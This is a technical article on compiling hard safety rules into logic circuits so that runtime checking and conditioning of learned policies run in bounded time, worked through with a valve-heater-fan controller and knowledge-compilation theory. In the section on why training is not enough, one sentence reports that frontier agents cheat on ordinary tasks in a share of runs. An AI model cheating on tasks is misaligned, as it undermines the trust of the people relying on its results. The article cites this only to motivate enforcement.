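# Compiling Hard Safety Constraints into Tractable Circuits for Runtime Enforcement

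## Hard constraints, learned policies and the two tasks of enforcement

A hard safety constraint is a rule that a machine-learning system must never break. Engineers compile the constraint by translating it into a circuit or an automaton before the system is deployed. At run time, a short program makes one pass over that structure and either tests an output against the rule or removes the forbidden outputs from the system's options. The size of the structure determines how long the pass takes, so engineers know the maximum time in advance. The technique comes from knowledge compilation, a branch of artificial intelligence that emerged in the 1990s to speed up logical reasoning. Researchers have since applied it to image classifiers, reinforcement-learning controllers, language models and software agents.

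A policy is a learned model that assigns a probability to each possible output, which may be an action, a set of labels or a text. A hard constraint is a rule that every output must satisfy, with no trade-off against reward or accuracy. For a delivery robot, "never enter the stairwell" is a hard constraint, but a speeding penalty in its reward is not, because saving enough time can outweigh the penalty.

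### Why training is not enough

Training moves probability away from outputs that break a rule, but it rarely moves all of it. For example, the final layer of a multi-label classifier usually turns each label's score s into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which lies strictly between 0 and 1 for every finite score. If the layer treats the labels as independent, the probability of a whole output is a product of such numbers, so every forbidden combination keeps some probability however long training lasts. Adding a penalty for violations to the training objective shrinks that probability but cannot make it zero. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) notes that such penalties guarantee nothing once training is over.

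This argument doesn't apply to a system that reports only its most probable answer, but such a system can still break the rules. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) wrote 243 rules for a set of driving videos with 41 labels, most of them like "a traffic light is never both red and green". More than 90% of the predictions from six then state-of-the-art video models broke at least one rule. Some of these violations are probably missing labels rather than contradictory ones, since an empty set of labels already breaks two of the rules. But all six models sometimes labeled a light both red and green, and adding the rules to the training loss did not significantly reduce the number of predictions that broke a rule.

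Stronger models break rules less often. On synthetic tasks with Boolean rules, Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, measured violations in roughly 4 to 10% of a plain network's outputs. A more expressive model, which predicts each output variable given the earlier ones, broke the rules in 0 to 1.1% of cases without having been given them. This is the best evidence for leaving enforcement out, but it is a count over test inputs, and they state that the model comes with no guarantee. Frontier agents also still cheat sometimes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks at 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026.

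*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) separates training from enforcement most cleanly. Its networks draw a path across a map from the game Warcraft II, and a constraint layer forces the path to be connected and to reach the goal. Networks trained with the layer but run without it drew valid paths 60.5% of the time on 12×12 maps and 9.4% of the time on 30×30 maps, about the same as networks that never had the layer (62.5% and 6.4%). Adding the layer only at run time, to a network trained without it, made every path valid at both sizes.

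A separate component can therefore make the probability of a violation exactly zero, where training only makes it small. *Position* (2026), a paper on certified correctness in neural constraint reasoning, describes the difference as satisfying constraints "often, not always". A general-purpose logic solver can already rule out violations, and in the driving study one corrected forbidden label sets in a few milliseconds at most. But a solver has no useful bound on its running time. *Position* gives typical times from microseconds to seconds, and an exponential worst case. A controller that must act ten times a second needs each answer before the next action is due, so the component's second task is to guarantee that the answer arrives in time.

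### Rules as formulas

A Boolean variable is either 1 (true) or 0 (false). An assignment gives a value to every variable, and a satisfying assignment makes a formula true. Most practical rules are written in conjunctive normal form (CNF). A literal is a variable or its negation (¬), a clause joins literals with OR (∨), and a CNF formula joins clauses with AND (∧). Any propositional formula has an equivalent in CNF, and CNF is fairly easy for people to read and write. Each of the 243 driving rules is one clause, and together they allow 4,985,868 of the 2^41 possible label sets, about one in 441,000.

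In a much smaller case, a controller decides at each step whether to open a valve (V), run a heater (H) and run a fan (F). Its network currently assigns these actions independent probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. The plant has two rules, that V and H must never be on together and that H requires F. In CNF, these rules are (¬V ∨ ¬H) ∧ (¬H ∨ F). Five of the eight possible assignments satisfy both.

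| V | H | F | Probability | Allowed? | Probability after conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.14 | yes | 0.250 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06 | yes | 0.107 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.14 | no: heater without fan | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06 | yes | 0.107 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21 | yes | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.09 | yes | 0.161 |
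| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21 | no: breaks both rules | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.09 | no: valve with heater | 0 |

The probabilities of the allowed rows add up to 0.14 + 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.56, so without enforcement the controller would break a rule 44% of the time. Choosing the most probable assignment would not reliably prevent this, because two rows tie for the highest probability at 0.21 and one of them breaks both rules.

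### Checking an output

Checking means deciding whether an output satisfies the constraint, or whether a partial output can still be completed so that it does. A program can check a complete output directly against the CNF formula, without compiling it, by confirming that each clause contains at least one true literal. For the driving rules, this takes at most about 700 lookups.

Partial outputs are harder to check, and they matter for any policy that builds its output in pieces, as a language model does word by word. The test begins by substituting the values already chosen. With V = 1, the valve formula reduces to ¬H ∧ (¬H ∨ F), which H = 0 satisfies, so the controller may continue. In *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, the standard survey of compiled forms, Darwiche and Marquis (2011) state in general that a formula is consistent with a set of fixed values exactly when the formula left after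 substitution has a satisfying assignment. They call the substitution "conditioning", which differs from the probabilistic sense used below.

A controller that only checks whether the values chosen so far break a clause can still reach a dead end, a partial output that cannot be completed without breaking a rule. Suppose the plant had a third rule, that V or H must be on. The partial output V = 0, F = 0 breaks none of the three clauses, but the third rule now requires the heater to be on, and the heater needs the fan, which is off. Detecting dead ends in general is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the formula, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

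### Conditioning a policy

A check can reject an output but does not say what to do instead. Conditioning does: it restricts the policy's distribution to the allowed outputs and rescales it to sum to one. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, write the operation for a neural network's output layer as

p(y) = q(y) · c(y) / Z,

where q is the network's own distribution over outputs y, c(y) is 1 if y satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise, and Z is the sum of q(y) · c(y) over all y. For the valve controller Z is 0.56, and dividing the allowed rows by it gives the last column of the table.

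The result keeps the relative probabilities of the allowed outputs. Opening only the valve was 3.5 times as probable as running only the fan (0.21 against 0.06), and it still is. Repair, the main alternative, replaces a forbidden output with a nearby allowed one and does not preserve these ratios. Repairing every forbidden row by switching the heater off would add the 0.21 from the row that breaks both rules to "valve only", raising it to 0.42, seven times the probability of "fan only". Repair can also reduce accuracy. When Giunchiglia and colleagues corrected driving predictions by changing as few labels as possible, all six models scored worse. Weighting the changes by how reliably the model predicts each label removed this drop.

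Conditioning also makes the variables dependent on one another. The heater's overall probability falls from 0.5 to about 0.11, and the fan's rises from 0.3 to 0.375. No rule directly raises the fan's probability. It rises because the rules remove mostly outputs with the fan off, and the probabilities of the remaining outputs are then rescaled. Three separate probabilities can no longer describe the controller, because V and H each still have a positive probability, but their combination has probability zero.

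Z is hard to compute because it is the sum of the probabilities of all assignments that satisfy a formula. Computing this sum is called weighted model counting ("model" is the logician's word for a satisfying assignment). Enumeration takes eight rows for the valve and about 2.2 trillion for the driving labels, and there is no known shortcut that works for every formula. If every probability is one half, each assignment weighs 1/2^n, where n is the number of variables, so Z multiplied by 2^n is the number of satisfying assignments. Computing Z is therefore at least as hard as counting those assignments, which is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Counting is also at least as hard as deciding satisfiability, which only requires determining whether the count is above zero. Even when clauses have two literals, like the valve's, satisfiability is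 easy but counting remains #P-hard. The same obstacle arises for constraints on text, where Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, trace it to counting the strings that an automaton accepts.

Drawing outputs from the policy until one passes the check avoids computing Z and samples from exactly the right distribution. For the valve, this takes 1/0.56, or about 1.8, draws on average. For the driving rules with uniform probabilities, it would take about 441,000. No fixed number of draws guarantees success in either case, so the method does not meet the requirement of a fixed time bound.

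### Paying once

Both hard problems are more manageable than they look because the rules stay the same from one step to the next. The only things that change are the network's probabilities, which depend on its inputs, and the part of the output that the policy has already fixed. Knowledge compilation exploits this by translating the formula offline into a form on which chosen queries take time polynomial in the form's size. This one-time work then serves every later query. Darwiche and Marquis add that a single consistency test would not justify the effort. The effort is worthwhile for a controller that runs the same query ten times a second for years.

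With the right kind of circuit, enforcement takes very little computation at runtime. Ahmed, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Entropy Regularization*, compute the total probability of the allowed outputs, and its gradient for training, in time linear in the size of the circuit. They also note that in the worst case the circuit is exponentially larger than the formula. Compilation does the hard computation before deployment, where an engineer can see how hard it is, but sometimes it is too hard to be practical. Konathala and colleagues report that the semantic probabilistic layer exceeded their limit of five seconds per training example even on 12×12 Warcraft maps, although its inventors had earlier used it successfully on Warcraft maps. How the rule was encoded may explain the difference, since the later team described a path as a walk unrolled over time, a formula that also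 allows walks that revisit a cell.

### What a guarantee is relative to

"Zero probability of a violation" refers to violations of a formula. *CAffNet* (2026), which builds linear constraints into a network's architecture, warns that its guarantee covers only the specified constraints, under the stated feasibility assumptions. The same limit applies across the field. For compiled constraints, the guarantee depends on four assumptions.

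1. The rule captures the hazard. Giunchiglia and colleagues do not claim that their 243 rules are complete, and they left out "never both moving towards and moving away" because errors in the videos' labels contradicted it. A rule may also cover too short a stretch of behaviour. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that runtime monitors for agents give only one-step or short-horizon guarantees.

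2. The facts fed to the rule are true. F = 1 records a command to the fan. If the motor has burnt out, the heater runs without airflow and the formula still comes out true. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves what a gate in front of a tool-using agent can enforce, given correct answers to the questions in its policy, and expressly does not promise "universal semantic safety". Whether an email contains personal data, for instance, is a question that only a fallible classifier answers.

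3. The compiled form equals the rule. Someone who turns "H requires F" around and encodes ¬F ∨ H gets a circuit that permits the heater without the fan. With eight rows the slip is obvious. With 2^41 it takes a mechanical proof of equivalence to find it.

4. An allowed output exists. Suppose maintenance staff lock the fan off while a frost-protection rule forces the heater on. No assignment satisfies all the rules, Z is 0, and conditioning would divide by zero. Buleshnyi and colleagues rule this out for their synthetic tasks by having a solver confirm that every possible input leaves at least one allowed output, and they discard any constraint that fails. A plant without such a proof needs a fallback action, and someone has to decide beforehand which rule the fallback may break.

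## Circuit properties that make checking and conditioning fast

CNF formulas make dead ends hard to detect and Z hard to compute because their clauses share variables. In the valve formula, (¬V ∨ ¬H) ∧ (¬H ∨ F), each clause is easy to satisfy alone, but a value of H chosen for one clause also affects the other. Knowledge compilation resolves these interactions in advance by producing a constraint circuit, a graph of AND and OR gates that outputs 1 exactly when the constraint holds. Its inputs are literals, so negation appears only at the variables. Several gates may share a subcircuit, which a program then evaluates once. The size of the circuit is its number of edges.

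A CNF formula is a circuit of this kind, with one AND gate on top of a row of OR gates. Extra restrictions on how the gates may combine their inputs make checking and conditioning fast.

### Decomposability finds dead ends

A circuit is decomposable if the inputs of every AND gate share no variables. Decomposable circuits with negation only at the variables are called decomposable negation normal form (DNNF) circuits. A program can find a satisfying assignment for a DNNF circuit in one bottom-up pass, as *Tractable Circuits in Database Theory* (2024) explains. At an OR gate, the program keeps an assignment from any input that has one. At an AND gate, it joins the assignments of all the inputs, which cannot conflict because they concern different variables. Without decomposability, this step can fail. For example, X and ¬X are each satisfiable, but X ∧ ¬X is not.

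The same pass tests whether a partial output can be completed without breaking a rule. The program gives a literal the value 0 if it contradicts a choice already made and 1 otherwise, then evaluates the gates. With the third rule, that V or H must be on, the valve controller has the decomposable form (V ∧ ¬H) ∨ (H ∧ ¬V ∧ F). Setting V = 0 and F = 0 turns both sides of the OR into 0, so the circuit outputs 0. No value of H can then satisfy all the rules, which a clause-by-clause check missed.

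Decomposability matters most. Darwiche and Marquis examined eight kinds of query and found that decomposability by itself allows fast tests for consistency and for whether a rule implies a given clause, while neither determinism nor smoothness by itself makes any of the eight tractable.

### Determinism prevents double counting

The same pass computes Z when numbers replace the truth values. Each literal gets its probability under the policy, an AND gate multiplies its inputs, and an OR gate adds them. Multiplication is correct for a policy with independent outputs, because the inputs of a decomposable AND gate share no variables. Addition is correct only if no assignment satisfies two inputs of the same OR gate.

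The original two valve rules are equivalent to ¬H ∨ (¬V ∧ F), which means the heater is off, or the valve is closed and the fan runs. This form is decomposable, but adding the probabilities of its two sides gives 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.62 instead of 0.56. The extra 0.06 is the probability of running only the fan, which is counted twice because it satisfies both sides of the OR. If the controller divided its allowed probabilities by 0.62, they would add up to 0.90 instead of 1.

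Splitting on H removes the overlap. In ¬H ∨ (H ∧ ¬V ∧ F), the heater is off in the first term and on in the second, and the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.56. A circuit is deterministic if at most one input of each OR gate can be true under any assignment. A deterministic DNNF is called a d-DNNF.

Decomposability is quick to check in a circuit, but determinism is harder because it depends on what the subcircuits mean. Capelli, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *A canonical generalization of OBDD* that deciding whether a given OR gate in a DNNF is deterministic is coNP-complete, as hard as proving that a formula has no satisfying assignment. Compilers avoid this problem by building decision gates, which are OR gates of the form (X ∧ α) ∨ (¬X ∧ β). The two sides of such a gate require opposite values of X, so they can't both be true. According to *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and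 Reasoning with d-DNNF* (2026), the leading d-DNNF compilers typically produce circuits of this type. An auditor can confirm that such a circuit is deterministic by checking the form of its OR gates.

### Smoothness accounts for missing variables

A circuit is smooth if all inputs of each OR gate mention the same variables. The circuit ¬H ∨ (H ∧ ¬V ∧ F) is not smooth, since its left side leaves out V and F. Z was still correct because the probabilities of a variable and its negation add up to one, so the missing factors would not have changed it. Other quantities can be wrong, such as the number of allowed outputs. To count them, a program gives every literal the value 1, and this circuit yields 1 + 1 = 2 instead of 5. Replacing ¬H by ¬H ∧ (V ∨ ¬V) ∧ (F ∨ ¬F) makes the circuit smooth without changing the rule, and the count becomes 1 × 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

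Smoothness also matters for finding the most probable allowed output, where each OR gate takes the maximum of its inputs instead of the sum. Suppose the network's probabilities for V, H and F change to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. In the unsmoothed circuit, the left side scores 0.3 and the right side scores 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.21, so the program would switch the heater off. But the best single output with the heater off has probability 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.09. The smooth circuit compares 0.09 with 0.21 and correctly runs the heater and fan. Determinism is unnecessary here because reaching the same assignment twice does not raise the maximum.

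| Question | Value of a literal | OR gate | AND gate | Properties needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can this partial output be completed? | 0 if contradicted, else 1 | any input is 1 | all inputs are 1 | decomposable |
| How probable are the allowed outputs together (Z)? | its probability | sum | product | decomposable, deterministic |
| How many outputs are allowed? | 1 | sum | product | decomposable, deterministic, smooth |
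| Which allowed output is most probable? | its probability | maximum | product | decomposable, smooth |

Making a circuit smooth takes less computation than giving it either of the other two properties. *A Circus of Circuits* (Amarilli, Arenas and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple procedure that adds the missing variables while keeping the circuit decomposable, in time proportional to the circuit's size times the number of variables. *Smoothing Structured Decomposable Circuits* (Shih, Beame and colleagues, 2019) reduced the time to nearly linear for circuits that split their variables in a consistent way.

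### Marginals and samples

A controller often needs more than Z, such as the probability of each action under the conditioned policy (its marginal) or a random draw from that policy.

A second pass, from the top down, computes all the marginals at once. It assigns each gate and literal a derivative, the rate at which Z changes with its value. The output gate has derivative 1. An OR gate passes its derivative unchanged to every input, and an AND gate passes each input its derivative multiplied by the values of the other inputs. A gate or literal that feeds several gates adds up the contributions it receives from them. This is the backpropagation algorithm used to train neural networks, applied to a circuit. Multiplying a literal's derivative by its probability gives the total probability of the allowed outputs that contain it.

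In the smooth valve circuit, F receives 0.5 from the heater-off side and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from the heater-on side, for a total of 0.7. Multiplying this by the fan's own probability of 0.3 gives 0.21, and dividing by Z gives 0.21/0.56 = 0.375, as in the conditioned table. In the unsmoothed circuit, F appears only on the heater-on side, so the same calculation would wrongly give 0.107.

To draw an output, the program starts at the top and picks one input of each OR gate it reaches, with probability proportional to the input's value. At an AND gate it follows every input. The valve program takes the heater-off side with probability 0.5/0.56, or about 0.893, and then draws V and F with their original probabilities. "Valve only" therefore has probability 0.893 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.375, again matching the table. No sequence of choices leads to a forbidden output, so the program never has to discard a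 draw.

### Why the running time has a fixed limit

Before deployment, an engineer can order the gates so that each one comes after its inputs. At run time the program evaluates them in that order, doing about one addition or multiplication per edge, with no searching or backtracking. The number of steps doesn't depend on the network's probabilities. On a processor that handles 100 million of these operations per second, a circuit with a million edges takes about 10 milliseconds, well within the 100 milliseconds available to a controller that acts ten times a second. The backward pass also does a fixed amount of work per edge.

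This calculation assumes fixed-precision numbers, which can round very small products to zero. In standard double precision, this happens to a product of 1,100 probabilities of one half. The program could then compute Z = 0 and report that no output is allowed when many are. Working with logarithms avoids the problem.

Some restricted circuits allow even faster checks. In an ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD), each node tests one variable and has one outgoing edge for each value, and every path tests the variables in the same order. Checking a complete output follows a single path, so it takes at most one test per variable, however large the diagram is. An OBDD for the valve tests H first and accepts if the heater is off; otherwise, it tests V, then F.

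### The knowledge compilation map

Stricter forms allow more operations but may need far larger circuits. Darwiche and Marquis's map, first published in 2002, shows this trade-off for more than a dozen forms. The table below covers five of them and adds the sentential decision diagram (SDD), which Darwiche introduced in 2011. An SDD generalizes an OBDD by splitting on groups of variables instead of one variable at a time. Disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of terms, each of which is an AND of literals. The table's entries come from *On the Role of Canonicity in Knowledge Compilation* (Van den Broeck and Darwiche, 2015).

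| Form | Consistency | Entailment of a clause | Counting | Equivalence | AND of two rules | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNF | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| DNF | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| DNNF | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| d-DNNF | yes | yes | yes | open | no | open |
| SDD | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, if both use the same variable tree | yes |
| OBDD | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, if both use the same variable order | yes |

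"Yes" means a polynomial-time algorithm exists, and "No" means none exists, though many "No" entries assume P ≠ NP. For the last two columns, the algorithm must return its result in the same form, so that it supports the same queries.

The map also ranks forms by succinctness. Form A is at least as succinct as form B if every circuit in B has an equivalent in A that is at most polynomially larger. DNNF is more succinct than d-DNNF, which is more succinct than OBDD, although in 2002 the result separating DNNF from d-DNNF relied on a standard assumption from complexity theory. Compiling can also shrink a rule. Bova (2015), in *Knowledge Compilation*, gives the example of parity, the rule that an odd number of n variables must be on. Its CNF grows exponentially with n, but it has an OBDD of size 2n + 1.

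Darwiche and Marquis advise engineers to list the operations an application needs, then choose the most succinct form that supports them all. A gate that only blocks dead ends can use a DNNF, while conditioning a policy with independent outputs needs a d-DNNF. If an operator locks a single actuator, either form works, because the lock only fixes one variable. If operators may add rules relating several variables while the system runs, the system has to combine circuits, which favors an SDD or OBDD.

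This advice is limited in practice because succinctness concerns whether a small circuit exists, not how long a compiler takes to find it. Theory and practice do seem to agree in this case. *d-DNNF Modulo Theories* (2026) reports that substantially more of its test formulas compiled into d-DNNF than into OBDDs or SDDs, and in much less time.

### Combining circuits requires a shared split

Joining two decomposable circuits with an AND gate generally breaks decomposability, because the circuits may share variables. The result is easy to repair only if both circuits divide their variables in the same way.

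Suppose both circuits separate the variables into a left group and a right group. The first is an OR of terms pᵢ ∧ sᵢ and the second an OR of terms qⱼ ∧ rⱼ, where p and q use only left variables and s and r only right ones. Their conjunction is

OR over all i and j of (pᵢ ∧ qⱼ) ∧ (sᵢ ∧ rⱼ).

The outer AND still separates the left variables from the right, and the program applies the same procedure to pᵢ ∧ qⱼ and sᵢ ∧ rⱼ, which involve fewer variables. If both original circuits are deterministic, so is the result. But if one circuit separates {A, B} from {C, D} and the other separates {A, C} from {B, D}, no such regrouping keeps the variables apart. Darwiche and Marquis show that even two OBDDs with different variable orders cannot be conjoined in polynomial time unless P = NP.

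A vtree, a binary tree whose leaves are the variables, specifies a consistent split. A circuit is structured if every AND gate has two inputs and, for some node of the vtree, one input uses only variables in the node's left subtree and the other uses only variables in its right subtree. An OBDD is the special case where every left child is a single variable.

The same requirement applies to multiplying a rule by a probability distribution. Independent probabilities work with any circuit because they factor along every split and can be attached to the literals. A distribution over dependent outputs may need its own circuit of sums and products, and the multiplication is then easy if that circuit and the rule's circuit share a vtree. Neural output layers use this construction to handle dependent outputs.

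Structure can make circuits larger. Conjoining two circuits of sizes n and m can produce one of size proportional to nm. Conjoining ten circuits with 100 edges each could, in the worst case, produce one with close to 100¹⁰ edges, which is why the map lists conjunction as easy for two rules but not for an unlimited number. A structured d-DNNF can also be exponentially larger than an unrestricted one for the same rule.

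Choosing the wrong vtree can increase circuit size just as much. Suppose a robot has 32 zones, with five bits giving the current zone and 32 more recording which zones are open. The rule is that the current zone must be open. An OBDD that tests the zone number first then needs to test only one of the other bits, and its size grows linearly with the number of zones. An OBDD that tests the 32 permission bits first needs a separate node for each combination of their values, which takes about 2³², or 4.3 billion, nodes. Capelli and colleagues use this function, the multiplexer, to show how much the order affects size. Two rules may each have a small circuit only under orders that make the other's large, in which case no shared order keeps both small.

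### How much the SDD gains and loses

Each OR gate in an SDD splits into cases, and each case pairs a condition on the left variables, called a prime, with a condition on the right variables, called a sub. The primes must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. For the valve, the primes can be H and ¬H, with the subs "¬V ∧ F" and "true". Because exactly one prime is always true, negating an SDD only requires negating its subs. In the valve example, this means the rules are broken exactly when the heater is on and "¬V ∧ F" is false.

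This extra freedom can make an SDD exponentially smaller than an OBDD. Bova (2016) settled this long-open question in *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs*, using the hidden weighted bit function. This function counts how many of its n variables are on and, if the count is i, returns the value of the i-th variable. Every OBDD for it has exponential size, because an OBDD reads the variables in a fixed order and the relevant variable is unknown until the count is finished. The SDD uses 2n cases, such as "exactly three variables are on, and the third is one of them". Each case has a small OBDD, so the total size is on the order of n³.

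Free binary decision diagrams, which test each variable at most once on any path but may use different orders on different paths, can be smaller than SDDs. Beame and Liew found functions for which this gap is exponential. Bollig and Buttkus (2018), in *On the Relative Succinctness of Sentential Decision Diagrams*, later found functions with small SDDs whose free diagrams all have exponential size. Free diagrams support counting and negation but cannot be conjoined efficiently unless P = NP, so even where they are smaller, they are of little use in a system that must combine rules.

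Structured d-DNNFs can be much smaller than SDDs, but they support fewer operations efficiently. They allow efficient conjunction and all the queries in the table, but not efficient negation, disjunction or removal of a variable. *Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed Under Negation* (Vinall-Smeeth, 2024) shows that for every size n, some function has a structured d-DNNF of size n, but its negation needs size n raised to roughly the power log n, which outgrows every polynomial. Because SDDs can be negated efficiently, these functions cannot have small SDDs either.

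Negation matters because engineers often find it more natural to describe the hazard than the safe behaviour. A d-DNNF for the hazard can still answer some questions about the safe outputs without being negated. Their total probability is one minus the probability of the hazard, and a similar subtraction gives each marginal. A program could also draw a safe output one variable at a time, with a new pass through the circuit for each variable. But subtraction introduces rounding errors, which may give a forbidden output a tiny positive probability instead of zero. It also does not help find the most probable safe output.

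### The price of a unique circuit

A form is canonical if each rule has exactly one circuit for a given vtree or variable order. Canonical circuits make equivalence trivial to test and let a compiler detect when it has built the same subcircuit twice. An SDD becomes canonical after compression, which merges all cases with the same sub, and trimming, which removes redundant gates.

Van den Broeck and Darwiche proved that compression can make a circuit exponentially larger. For example, suppose m alarms are ranked by priority, each has its own interlock, and the highest-priority alarm that sounds must have its interlock closed. One SDD lists 2m + 1 cases according to which alarm that is, if any, and whether its interlock is closed, and its size grows with m². Compression merges these into two cases, "allowed" and "forbidden". With the vtree used in the proof, the circuit must then separate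 interlocks from alarms, and each of the 2^m interlock settings leaves a different condition on the alarms, so 30 alarms produce more than a billion cases.

Conjoining two canonical SDDs, or fixing a single variable in one, can therefore take exponential time if the result must also be canonical. Even so, in Van den Broeck and Darwiche's experiments, building SDDs from smaller ones was much more feasible with compression than without it, probably because merging equal parts keeps the intermediate circuits small. This problem does not arise at run time, because a program fixes a variable just by changing the values of two literals, without making the circuit canonical again.

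Capelli and colleagues propose tree decision diagrams to avoid the conflict. These follow a vtree, as SDDs do, but their canonical form is also the smallest one for that vtree, and combining two of them takes polynomial time. In exchange, they give up some succinctness, since the hidden weighted bit function again needs exponential size. Capelli and colleagues have not yet built a compiler for these diagrams, so the diagrams' practical value is unknown.

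### Which questions remain open

Several questions that Darwiche and Marquis left open in their original map have since been answered. One was whether DNNFs are at least as succinct as prime implicates, the CNF formulas that list every minimal clause a rule implies. *A Strongly Exponential Separation of DNNFs from CNF Formulas* (Bova, Capelli and colleagues, 2014) showed that they are not, by finding short formulas of this type for which every equivalent DNNF has exponential size.

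The two "open" entries in the d-DNNF row appear to be unresolved. Vinall-Smeeth's proof uses the shared vtree and does not carry over to unrestricted d-DNNFs, so negating those might still be easy. No one has found a polynomial-time algorithm that decides with certainty whether two d-DNNFs are equivalent, or proved that the problem is hard.

A randomized test for whether two circuits are equivalent works well enough for most purposes. A program replaces each variable's probability with a random number r from a large finite field, assigns 1 − r to the variable's negation, and evaluates both circuits. Equivalent circuits always give the same result, and circuits for different rules almost always give different results. Repeating the test with new random numbers makes the chance of missing a difference as small as the engineer wants.

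## How rules are compiled, verified and run

Compilers produce these circuits in two ways. A top-down compiler searches through the possible assignments of a CNF formula and records the search as a circuit. A bottom-up compiler builds a small diagram for each clause and then conjoins the diagrams.

### Top-down compilers

A top-down compiler applies four steps to the whole formula, then to each smaller formula that results.

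1. If the formula is already true or false, the compiler returns that constant.
2. If it has compiled the same formula before, it reuses the stored circuit.
3. If the clauses fall into groups that share no variables, it compiles each group separately and joins the results with an AND gate.
4. Otherwise, it picks a variable, compiles the formula once with the variable on and once with it off, and joins the results with a decision gate.

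These steps always produce a d-DNNF. Suppose the compiler picks H in the valve formula, (¬V ∨ ¬H) ∧ (¬H ∨ F). If the heater is off, both clauses are true. If it is on, ¬V and F remain, and they share no variables. The result is ¬H ∨ (H ∧ ¬V ∧ F), the deterministic circuit that gave Z = 0.56.

Reusing stored circuits saves a lot of space. Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting*, give an example with four variables, where x₁ and x₂ must never both be on and x₃ must equal x₄. Their formula states the equality twice, once for x₁ on and once for x₁ off, so the compiler can't split it into independent parts until it branches on x₁. Both branches then contain "x₃ equals x₄", and the compiler builds a circuit for it only once. They also measured sharing in 122 much larger circuits. Without it, the circuits would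 have been a median of 11.6 times as large, and at most 52,410 times.

d4, which Jean-Marie Lagniez and Pierre Marquis introduced in 2017, is a widely used compiler of this type. A newer one, Panini, has a special gate for variables that must be equal. If a formula implies x = y, Panini replaces y with x in the rest of the formula and records the equality next to it. *CCDD* (Lai, Meel and Yap, 2022) shows that counting the allowed assignments remains fast, because each recorded equality halves the count. *Panini* (Lai, Meel and Yap, 2025) reports shorter compilation times and smaller circuits than existing compilers. The paper's model counter solved 885 test formulas, while the best earlier one solved 843. The 2022 paper already contained these figures, so they don't show how Panini compares with more recent tools.

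Panini's equality gates are less convenient for conditioning a policy. Halving the count is correct only if both values of y have equal weight. Otherwise, the program has to combine y's probability with x's, and a subcircuit that several gates share may then need a different value for each gate.

### Bottom-up compilers

To conjoin two OBDDs, a bottom-up compiler traverses both at once and creates a node for each pair of positions it reaches. With the order H, V, F, the valve's first clause becomes a diagram that tests H, then V, and its second becomes one that tests H, then F. The combined diagram has three nodes. It accepts if the heater is off, because both original diagrams do, and otherwise tests V, then F.

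De Colnet and Mengel (2021) write in *Lower Bounds on Intermediate Results in Bottom-Up Knowledge Compilation* that a shared vtree is the only known property that makes DNNFs easy to conjoin. Bottom-up compilers therefore produce OBDDs, with packages such as CUDD and BuDDy, or SDDs, with the SDD package or the Python library PySDD. Ahmed and colleagues use OBDD and SDD tools to build the constraint circuits for their neural output layer. With a bottom-up compiler, an engineer can add a rule to an existing diagram with one more conjunction, while a top-down compiler would normally start again.

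### Variable order

Suppose a controller sends n command bits x₁, ..., xₙ to an actuator and reads back n bits y₁, ..., yₙ. The rule is that xᵢ equals yᵢ for every i.

An OBDD that tests the variables in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, … needs one node for each xᵢ and two for each yᵢ, one for each value of xᵢ, so its size is 3n. An OBDD that tests every x before any y is much larger. Each of the 2ⁿ settings of the x variables requires a different setting of the y variables, so no two can lead to the same node. The diagram therefore has 2ⁿ nodes for y₁ alone and 3(2ⁿ − 1) in total. For 20 pairs, the interleaved order gives 60 nodes and the separated order about 3.1 million.

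Finding the best order is NP-hard, so compilers rely on heuristics. A top-down compiler handles this rule easily because the pairs share no variables, so it can split them before branching.

### Large intermediate diagrams

Even when the final diagram is small, a bottom-up compiler may have to build a huge one first. For example, a compiler might use the separated order, conjoin the 20 equality rules and then add a rule that every x must be off. The final diagram needs only 40 nodes to check that all 40 variables are off, but the compiler has already built one with 3.1 million nodes. It could have avoided this by starting with the rule that every x is off.

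De Colnet and Mengel found formulas whose final circuit has constant size, but for which every bottom-up compilation produces an exponentially large circuit along the way, regardless of the order of conjunction. This holds for both OBDDs and SDDs, even if the compiler changes the vtree between steps, and the proof needs no unproven assumptions.

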